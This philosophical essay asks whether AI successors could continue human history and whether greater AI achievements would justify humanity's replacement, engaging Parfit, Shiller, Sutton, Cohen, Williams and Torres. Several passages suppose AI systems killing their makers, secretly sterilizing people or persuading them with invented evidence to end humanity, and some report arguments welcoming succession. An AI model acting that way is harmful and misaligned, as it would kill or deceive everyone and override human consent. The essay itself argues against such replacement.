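One might defend Moravec's optimism by analogy with Parfit's theory of personal survival. Parfit imagines that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different body. Two people wake up, each with his character and apparent memories of his life. They are not the same person as each other, so Parfit can't be identical to both, and there is no reason why he should be one rather than the other. He concludes that he would be neither. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and the success of the other doesn't make his relation to the first person any worse. He therefore thinks his relation to each of them contains everything worth wanting in ordinary survival. On his view, survival matters because of psychological continuity and connectedness, not identity.

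Parfit calls two people, or one person at two times, psychologically connected when direct links hold between them, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that someone later carries out. Connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many links from one day to the next as there are in nearly every actual person's life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so an old man may be continuous with a boy whose life he barely remembers.

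By analogy, the continuity of our culture would matter in humanity's survival, rather than our remaining the same species. Books, methods and unfinished plans would take the place of a person's memories and intentions. On this view, if AI systems kept enough of these books, methods and plans from one generation to the next, humanity would have everything worth wanting in survival.

The philosophers discussed here come close to this analogy but do not draw it. Sauchelli cites Parfit on brain transplants but uses the psychological approach to decide what we are, whereas Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. Lavazza and Vilaça also rely on psychological continuity, but mainly between individual people and their robots. Parfit often compared persons with nations, but he did so to explain what persons are, not what would count as the survival of humanity. Bostrom's remark that the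 species concept may not match what we value is similar but does not appeal to personal survival.

The analogy helps rebut the idea that everything depends on whether our successors are *Homo sapiens*, but it fails in other respects. Parfit's argument is powerful because survival seems able to branch and identity cannot. A history can branch without paradox. Latin became French, Italian and several other languages, and nobody has to ask which is the real continuation of Latin. So we do not need a theory of survival to see that humans and AI systems could both continue the same civilization.

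A more serious difference is that culture has no point of view. Continuity matters to me partly because I look forward to some of my future experiences and dread others, but humanity as a whole does not look forward to anything. If AI systems killed everyone but preserved every book, our culture would still be continuous. An analogy that counts this as humanity's survival leaves out what each person means by surviving.

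The analogy also fails for copies of particular individuals. A robot might know that a girl broke her arm at the age of nine, how she cried, and what the hospital smelled like. But knowing these things is different from seeming to remember them, and a robot without consciousness can't seem to remember anything. Parfit allowed any reliable cause to preserve psychological continuity, but there must be psychological connections to preserve. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves say that an heir that succeeds no one in particular can't have continuity of experience with specific individuals. Even an heir that does succeed a particular person may have no more than a very detailed biography of them.

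If we measure humanity's survival by connectedness, the results are awkward for anyone who thinks achievements must be ours. Suppose each century keeps 90% of the beliefs, customs and works of the previous century. That is a strong link at every step. After 1,000 years about 35% of the original culture is left, and after 10,000 years

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 0.003%. Parfit's believers expect the highest achievements in the distant future, where even our human descendants would have almost nothing directly in common with us. They could appeal to continuity instead, since the chain never breaks. But AI systems could also keep an unbroken chain, and perhaps a better one, because they could store more and forget less.

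### Finishing what people began

A successor can also continue our history by working on the same problems. There is a recent example from mathematical physics. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains. Physicists used it successfully with approximations and simulations, but nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory makes mathematical sense. Mathematical physicists had proved this for simpler theories, but few tried it for Yang–Mills because the problem seemed too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on.

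On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, which is the first part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The second part, which concerns the smallest possible mass of the theory's particles, was still open in late November. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts behind the October 26 announcements as "a form of raw research data", which outside experts would help turn into scientific understanding. Instead of posting the Yang–Mills proof online, the company took it to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who formed a committee to examine it. The committee included Arthur Jaffe, a major figure in the earlier effort to make such theories rigorous, and Michael Douglas, who had followed progress on the problem for twenty years.

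Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, say the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

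This suggests that continuing a human project requires knowing what people were trying to find out, as well as producing correct results. A correct proof about a slightly different theory would have contributed to mathematics, but it would not have finished what people had begun. The blogger at 4 gravitons had doubted that AI would settle Yang–Mills soon for a similar reason. To the blogger, the problem looked partly social, since one expert might be sure of having solved it while another found the same solution completely unsatisfactory. AI successors would have to settle such disputes about our intentions without being able to ask us.

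AI successors might also forget whose work they were finishing. Douglas and colleagues report that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited", though they do not say whether the model or the people at OpenAI were responsible. Either way, the proof depended on that work. James Watson and Francis Crick relied on Rosalind Franklin's data in 1953 without crediting her properly, and their model of DNA still continued research that included hers. Poor acknowledgement is unfair to the people who did the earlier work, but a successor's work can belong to our history even if it does not credit them.

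Without acknowledgement, though, nobody may know that the work belongs to our history. In this case, living experts recognized whose names were missing. AI systems learn from millions of documents at once and can absorb a method without keeping track of who invented it. If successors never recorded their sources, they might eventually use our mathematics every day without knowing that there had been mathematicians before them. Their work would still depend on ours, but they could hardly see it as part of a shared effort. Anyone who cares about our history therefore has reason to want successors to credit their sources as well as prove good theorems.

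The Yang–Mills proof is a limited precedent because people posed the problem, ran the model and judged the result. It shows that a machine can advance a human project while humans are there to define it. Most people have never heard of Yang–Mills theory, and a small group of specialists had kept working on the problem for decades. If the proof counts as humanity finishing something, it doesn't count because many humans were trying to finish it.

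### Five heirs

An heir could have some of these connections to humanity without the others, so it helps to compare several possible heirs. Suppose that in every case humanity has died out and the heir later completes our physics.

| Heir | Made by us? | Learned from our culture? | Memories and character of particular people? | Takes up our projects? | Acknowledges us? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
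| Uploaded people | Yes | Yes | Yes, if uploading works | Probably | Probably |
| AIs raised in human culture | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| AIs that killed their makers | Yes | Probably | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Aliens who find our archives | No | Yes, but late | No | If they choose to | If they choose to |
| Aliens who never heard of us | No | No | No | No | No |

Uploaded people have the strongest claim to belong to humanity's history. If a physicist uploaded her mind halfway through a calculation and finished it a week later, she would have finished her own work, at least if she was still conscious. Finneron-Burns's definition excludes the second half of the calculation from humanity's history, which seems a good reason to doubt the definition.

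Whether AIs raised in human culture would belong to humanity's history depends largely on whether they take up our projects. If they wanted to know how nature works, studied what we had learned and continued from there, I think it would be natural to say that they had completed our physics, much as a student completes a dead teacher's book.

AI successors might continue some human projects and not others. If they finished physics but left the Sagrada Família incomplete, only part of our history would have continued.

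AIs that killed their makers could have nearly all the same connections. Lavazza and Vilaça say that a superintelligence which replaced us would be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it, and it would contain much of what they had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had good and bad descendants. This seems right as a description of history. According to tradition, a Roman soldier killed Archimedes in 212 BC while he was studying a diagram. If the soldier had then finished the proof Archimedes was working on, that proof would still have belonged to the history of Greek geometry.

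We would still not call the soldier who killed Archimedes his heir. In England and most American states, a murderer generally cannot inherit from his victim, although he may remain the victim's son. The law distinguishes descent from the right to inherit, and we can make a similar distinction for AI systems. Their physics would continue ours, but people who wanted humanity to share in the achievement would have little reason to be glad of it.

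Aliens who found our archives might belong to humanity's history even though their ancestors and teachers were not human. People who were not Greek continued Greek astronomy for centuries. In 964 the Persian astronomer al-Sufi revised Ptolemy's star catalogue from his own observations, and he belongs to the history of that science because he knew Ptolemy's work and improved it. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that human knowledge and skills could be a gift to extraterrestrial visitors. If the visitors used them to solve a problem we could not, they would be continuing our work, but they would not be if they had solved it before they arrived.

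Aliens who had never heard of us might discover the same laws of nature. The Maya used a zero without learning of it from Asia, and their zero plays no part in the history of the one we write today. It belongs to human history only because the Maya were human, a connection the aliens would lack. If humanity were extinct, someone who cares about the ideal goods wherever they occur could still be delighted by the aliens' physics, but anyone who thinks the achievements must be ours would have to say that our own physics was unfinished and that nobody was left who could finish it.

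## Whether greater achievements by successors would justify giving up humanity

Parfit's believers in ideal goods care most about the highest achievements. If AI systems would eventually do better science and write better music than people, these believers might have to accept the end of humanity in exchange for those greater achievements. A few philosophers and AI researchers recommend that humanity make way for its successors, or at least say we should not mind if it does.

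### Shiller's case for replacement

The most carefully worked out argument for replacing humanity is about welfare. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love. It also assumes that leaving out our worst traits will be fairly easy. Evolution shaped our ancestors to survive, not to be happy. As a result, we age, want things we cannot have and treat each other cruelly, but artificial minds need not.

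Shiller's main moral premise is that we should make the lives of future generations much better whenever this requires relatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those future beings are. He supports it with the widely accepted principle that we should not make ourselves slightly richer by leaving future generations far worse off. Ruining the climate would also change who exists, so, as with the policies that troubled Parfit, it must be wrong because we would be choosing a worse future over a better one. Someone who passes up a much better future makes the same choice, so Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts the duty not to harm the future should accept the reason to benefit it.

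Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial beings with better lives. Shiller concludes that once we can build these beings, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free up those resources.

He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last. He would not stop anyone from having children, and he claims only that replacing ourselves would be good and decent, not that we have a duty to do it. The last humans would not have to be lonely, because their artificial offspring would keep them company.

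Shiller considers an objection close to the concerns of people who believe in ideal goods. A good life may include difficult accomplishments, as Bradford holds, and only imperfect beings find anything difficult. Shiller replies that we could give the new minds whatever imperfections would improve their lives, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had exactly the right ones. We don't teach our children to be bad with money so that becoming solvent later will mean more to them. His reply seems right, though it would be odd for engineers to make a mind slower at proofs so that it could be proud of completing them.

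### The same argument about achievements

Shiller's argument can be restated with achievements in place of welfare.

1. AI successors could achieve much greater things than humanity would.
2. If we can make the achievements of the future much greater at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should.
3. The resources that keep humanity going would produce greater achievements if successors had them instead.
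4. Giving up humanity would cost us comparatively little.

AI successors could plausibly achieve greater things than humans in mathematics, but this is much less certain in art and justice. Their work would also need to have the kind of value that believers in ideal goods care about, which may depend on whether the successors are conscious.

The moral premise loses much of its support in the new version. Suppose a government made everyone alive slightly more comfortable by closing every music school, and later generations were just as happy but had no great music. Many people would regret this decision, and a believer in ideal goods would call it terrible. But few would think it as wrong as leaving those generations a poisoned planet. If our duty not to reduce future achievements is only weak, it can't support a strong duty to increase them.

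The premise about resources assumes that humans and successors can't both have what they need. Suppose the successors' achievements would be worth *A* if they had everything, that leaving room for humanity would cost them a fraction *f* of this, and that a surviving humanity would achieve things worth *h*. Removing humanity then gains *fA* and loses *h*, so it increases the total only if

*fA* > *h*.

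If people need a tenth of all the resources, the successors' achievements would have to be worth more than ten times humanity's for replacing us to increase the total. For superintelligent successors, that is quite possible. But Shiller is thinking of the resources of a single planet, and the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If successors could collect the rest, they could leave the whole Earth to us and lose almost no energy. Even if their achievements were worth a billion times ours, taking the Earth as well would add less than half of what humanity would have achieved there. This calculation assumes that achievements increase in proportion to energy, which favors replacement, since a civilization probably learns less from its thousandth telescope than from its first.

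The result is similar for someone who cares only about the highest achievement. On the lottery model, successors who give up one attempt in 2.2 billion have a one in 2.2 billion chance of losing the highest achievement.

Shiller allows that we might keep a token number of people in small communities for the sake of diversity, so his argument supports having far fewer humans rather than none. Humans and successors might still fail to live together, because people might try to switch the successors off or the successors might want the Earth anyway. These are reasons to fear that successors will replace us, but they do not show that being replaced would be good.

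### People who welcome successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued for several years that people should prepare for AI succession instead of resisting it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He counted enhanced humans as possible successors alongside AI systems. He said we could choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring and "celebrate their achievements" or to be horrified because they are not us.

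Sutton's four reasons support a prediction about who will hold power, but they don't show that humanity will or should die out. The richest and most powerful people today have not replaced everyone else. His case for welcoming succession depends much more on comparing AI successors to offspring. But parents can be proud of their children's achievements without thinking that they themselves ought to disappear to make those achievements possible.

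Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, is more selective. He uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco. He thinks a worthy successor would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He sees a real danger that companies will race to build something unworthy, and has called for international coordination to prevent this. His standard would rule out most of the successors that people fear. But it depends on what each person would gladly accept, and people may disagree about that.

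Some advocates of succession think any objection to it is a prejudice. According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for siding with humans.

Most of these arguments are about whether a world of successors would be good. Whether it would make up for the loss of humanity and whether it would be permissible to bring it about are separate questions. If parents whose child has died have another, the second child's life may be wonderful, but it does not make up for the loss of the first. And nobody may kill a child to make room for a more gifted one, however much the gifted child would achieve.

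### Keeping what is already valuable

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. He compares adding something worth 5 to the world without destroying anything with adding something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. The total increases by 5 either way, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but Cohen would keep what already exists. If we think of humanity as the existing thing, the choice is between living alongside fairly accomplished successors and making way for brilliant ones.

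Cohen thought that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the first as a mere container for beauty. Similarly, a greater achievement doesn't seem to cancel the loss of an earlier one. Only seven of Sophocles' more than 120 plays survive complete. Shakespeare may have been the greater playwright, but few people think *King Lear* makes up for the lost plays.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should not care about valuable things only for the amount of value in them, but he doubts that this is enough to show that we should keep them. If you lose one of Princess Diana's dresses in the course of acquiring another of hers that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree, it is not obvious that you have much to regret. This example is a weaker objection to keeping humanity, because AI successors would not be a second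 humanity in the way that the new dress is a second dress of Diana's.

Another of Nebel's objections is more serious here. Suppose we had a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could recover the lost original only by destroying the fake. Nebel thinks we should recover the original, but Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep the fake because it is the one that exists. Now suppose AI systems had replaced humanity and could bring people back from frozen embryos only by ceasing to exist themselves. If the AI systems were valuable, Cohen's principle would count against bringing people back. A conservative therefore has reason to be careful before building successors, since they would be as entitled to this protection as we are.

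It is also hard to say how strong the bias should be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a Crooked Timber post about an early version of Cohen's paper, quotes Cohen's request that readers not expect him to say how much weight this truth has against others. The answer matters a great deal when the future could last a billion years. Let *b* be the extra weight that a conservative gives to keeping humanity. Removing humanity then loses *h* + *b* instead of *h*, but whatever the size of *b*, the successors' achievements could in principle be great enough to outweigh this loss. The length of the future therefore strengthens the argument for replacement as well as Parfit's argument against extinction. Conservatism protects humanity much better if humans and their successors can coexist, because the bias then has to outweigh only the small share of achievements that our presence would prevent.

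Mogensen says that Johann Frick applied Cohen's idea to humanity as a whole. Frick thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that anyone who recognizes this will want humanity to continue. This explains why many people hope humanity will last indefinitely but do not want there to be as many people as possible at any one time.

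Frick's view may be too easy to satisfy. If 40,000 people lived on a reserve, where machines fed them and ran everything outside the fence, humanity would still exist, perhaps even by Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Shiller could accept this outcome too, since it is roughly what he means by a token population. But most people who hope for humanity's survival would be disappointed, presumably because they want people to keep directing their own history. The argument from the capacities Frick cites does not clearly explain why that should matter if the reserve is comfortable.

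### What people would lose

In the first lecture of *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most of us would feel profound dismay, partly because valuing something nearly always means wanting it to last. Few of us, he thinks, would be indifferent just because we would not be there to see it, or would weigh all the joy that would end against all the suffering to decide whether it was good news.

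Scheffler also thinks many current projects, such as cancer research, his main example, would seem less worthwhile. A cure may be a long way off, and its value lies mostly in helping many people over a long time. Scientists who knew about the asteroid might therefore lose interest, even if they expected to find a cure next year.

AI successors would preserve the point of only some human projects. Suppose people expected humanity to die out peacefully soon after their own deaths and leave the world to AI systems. A physicist could still hope that someone would finish her theory, but a cancer researcher could not expect his work to help many patients, because machines do not get cancer. A novelist writing about jealousy would have readers only if the successors could make sense of jealousy. Even brilliant successors would be no comfort to those doing much of the work in medicine, teaching and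 politics, because that work is for people.

Nebel describes the more general argument that Scheffler later gave for favouring what exists. Valuing something involves being attached to it, and we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, so nobody can now value a future replacement as she values what it would replace. This counts against giving up humanity for successors we have never met. But it helps Parfit's believers in ideal goods less than they might hope, because they care mostly about works that do not exist yet, and we are no more acquainted with the human symphonies of the year 3000 than with those of machines.

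Reasons based on attachment also depend on who has the attachment. They have little force for someone like Sutton, who seems to feel at least as much pride as loss at the prospect of succession. They could weaken over time, too. If replacement took ten generations and affectionate machines helped to raise the children, the last people might mind the end of humanity much less than we do. The objection from attachment would then be weaker, even though nobody had refuted it.

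The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a related argument about human enhancement. According to Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, Agar worries that radical enhancement would change people's outlook so much that it would alienate them from what they now value. Agar thinks we should avoid this even if we would gain new and objectively better sources of value. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he also suggests that we are most interested in feats we can to some extent imagine performing ourselves. Chess seems to support this, since many more people follow the human world championship than matches between programs, even though computers have been far better than any person for about twenty years.

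Chess is a poor guide to science, though, because chess fans care about a contest between people. Someone who has wondered all her life what dark matter is will want to know the answer even if a machine finds it. Davies also doubts that enhancing people's minds or extending their lives would change their outlook as severely as Agar predicts. And if successors replaced us, nobody would lose their values by being enhanced, since the successors would be new beings who may never have had those values. Agar's point about interest still applies to us now. If no human could follow or imagine attempting the greatest achievements of the future, it is hard to care about them as much as their greatness seems to deserve.

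### Taking humanity's side

In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams defended the preference that Page called speciesist. He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which human beings are either important or unimportant. Things matter to somebody, and human beings matter to us. In his view, someone's being human can therefore be a reason for us to help her, however intelligent or talented she is, and we do not owe a justification that would satisfy every other rational being.

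Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who learn a great deal about us and conclude that things here will never improve until they remove us. He thought that once they had made their case, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, applies Williams's question to a hostile invasion. It also argues that aliens who were morally more advanced than us would not experiment on us, because even humans can see the case for not interfering with less developed civilizations. This suggests a problem for anyone who expects successors to be more just than us as well as better at science and art. Removing us against our will would be strong evidence that they were not more just.

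In a 2009 reply to Williams, Julian Savulescu suggested that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) summarizes several of his objections. Savulescu thinks Williams underestimates how much favouring our own species resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory of reasons, which holds, roughly, that people have reasons only because of what they already care about. On that theory, someone who does not care about humanity may have no reason to side with it.

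Peter Singer has pointed out that people also ask "Which side are you on?" in ethnic and ideological conflicts, often to make any doubt look like treason. A German asked this in 1943 should not have chosen a side based on his nationality.

Grau defends Williams, as does Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013). Racism and siding with humanity do seem to differ. Racists usually claim that their victims are inferior, which is false, whereas someone who sides with humanity can admit that the successors are better at everything. The German example is not quite parallel either, because the German would have been siding with human beings whichever side he took. Still, Singer is right that loyalty has limits. If people tried to enslave peaceful, conscious machines, being human would not oblige anyone to help the enslavers. Williams gives us a good reason not to give up our place to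 successors just because they would achieve more, but no reason to mistreat them.

### Whether humanity deserves to be kept

Cohen wanted to keep only things that are valuable on the whole. He did not think, for example, that we should keep an unjust institution because it has some good features. Mogensen argues that this makes conservatism less useful for defending humanity's survival. If the human future would contain so much suffering that a utilitarian would prefer extinction, that is strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole, in which case conservatives have no reason to keep it. This objection matters less for the choice between humanity and greater successors. Most advocates of replacement claim only that other lives or achievements would be better, not that human lives are bad, and Cohen's bias is supposed to apply in exactly that situation.

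Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". On one plausible reading, according to Mogensen, he means that it is no longer fitting to value humanity in the way one might value the Grand Canyon or the paintings of Fra Angelico. But this judgment treats the murderers and their victims as a single being. It would be very strange to tell the survivors' grandchildren that it matters less whether they have descendants because of what other people did to their family. Nozick's remark also supports AI successors only if we have reason to expect them to behave better than humanity has.

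Mogensen's last objection is that conservatism can also count against humanity. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have gone extinct at least as fast as species did in the five mass extinctions, and the total losses could become comparable within as little as three hundred years. If species are valuable in themselves, a conservative should want to protect them from us. Mogensen notes that writers on AI risk fear a machine intelligence that would do to us what we have done to other living things.

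The evolution of new species would not make up for the loss of existing ones. Today's tropical rainforests arose because of the asteroid impact that killed off most of the dinosaurs, but a conservative wants to keep the forests we have now. Telling people not to worry about human extinction because the machines will be magnificent offers much the same consolation. Anyone who rejects that consolation for human extinction should also reject it for the extinction of blue whales.

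This gives conservatives a strong reason to change how people live, but only a weak reason to give up humanity. Shiller suggests supporting a large artificial population on part of the Earth and letting the rest return to nature, but people could achieve much of the same benefit by farming less land. Successors would also protect other species only if they cared about them, and a superintelligence that wanted the land for solar panels might do more harm to whales and forests than we do.

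### Who may bring it about

Even if the successors would be good enough to make up for the loss of humanity, that would not settle whether anyone may kill people to make room for them. Torres compares what different views imply about extinction caused by a superintelligence that is assumed to have no moral value. In one case, it persuades everyone with good arguments that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. In another, it kills everyone with drones and pathogens.

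| View | Everyone freely stops having children | The AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Not bad | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further-loss views | Very bad, because of what extinction prevents | Very bad, for both reasons |
| Most pro-extinctionist views | Very good | The killing is very bad, but an empty world afterwards is better than a populated one |

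The views disagree completely about the peaceful extinction, but they all condemn the killing. Torres focuses more on what would be bad than on what would be wrong, but many of these philosophers also say that killing people would be wrong. David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children, as does the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Exceptions such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for someone to exterminate humanity with engineered diseases, are rare.

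Brilliant successors would not change this for most of these views. People who think extinction involves further losses would have less to regret, because the successors would supply some of what extinction prevents. But the victims would still suffer and die. Only someone who judges actions solely by their results and thinks enough achievement can outweigh eight billion deaths would have to approve of the killing. That person would also have to approve of killing one composer if it were the only way to make room for two better ones, which most people would take as a reason to reject the theory.

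Making the killing painless would not do much to justify it. Torres considers an AI that kills everyone instantly and without warning. Most people think that an early death is bad for someone even if she never feels it, though followers of Epicurus, who thought that death does not harm the person who dies, might find nothing bad in this case. On Scanlon's theory, anyone who wanted to go on living could reasonably reject a principle that allowed such killing.

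An AI system could also end humanity without killing anyone, for instance by secretly making everyone sterile, but people who wanted children would have had no say. Shiller's own respect for reproductive freedom rules this out. Torres's peaceful case also depends on the AI using good arguments. If it persuaded people with invented evidence or by exploiting their fears, it would be overriding their refusal less obviously.

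Voluntary extinction would require almost everyone to agree. By the highest estimate Torres mentions, a population needs about 40,000 people to survive in the long run, which is one in every 200,000 people alive today. If one person in a thousand kept having children, and each generation were a fifth larger than the last, those 8 million people would become 8 billion after 38 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Even if everyone alive now agreed to a gradual decline, with each generation half the size of the one before, the population would take 18 generations to fall below 40,000, and each generation would have to make the same decision again.

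People who want greater successors to replace humanity are free to have no children and to try to convince others. But they cannot consent to human extinction on everyone else's behalf, and neither can a company that builds a successor powerful enough to replace us.
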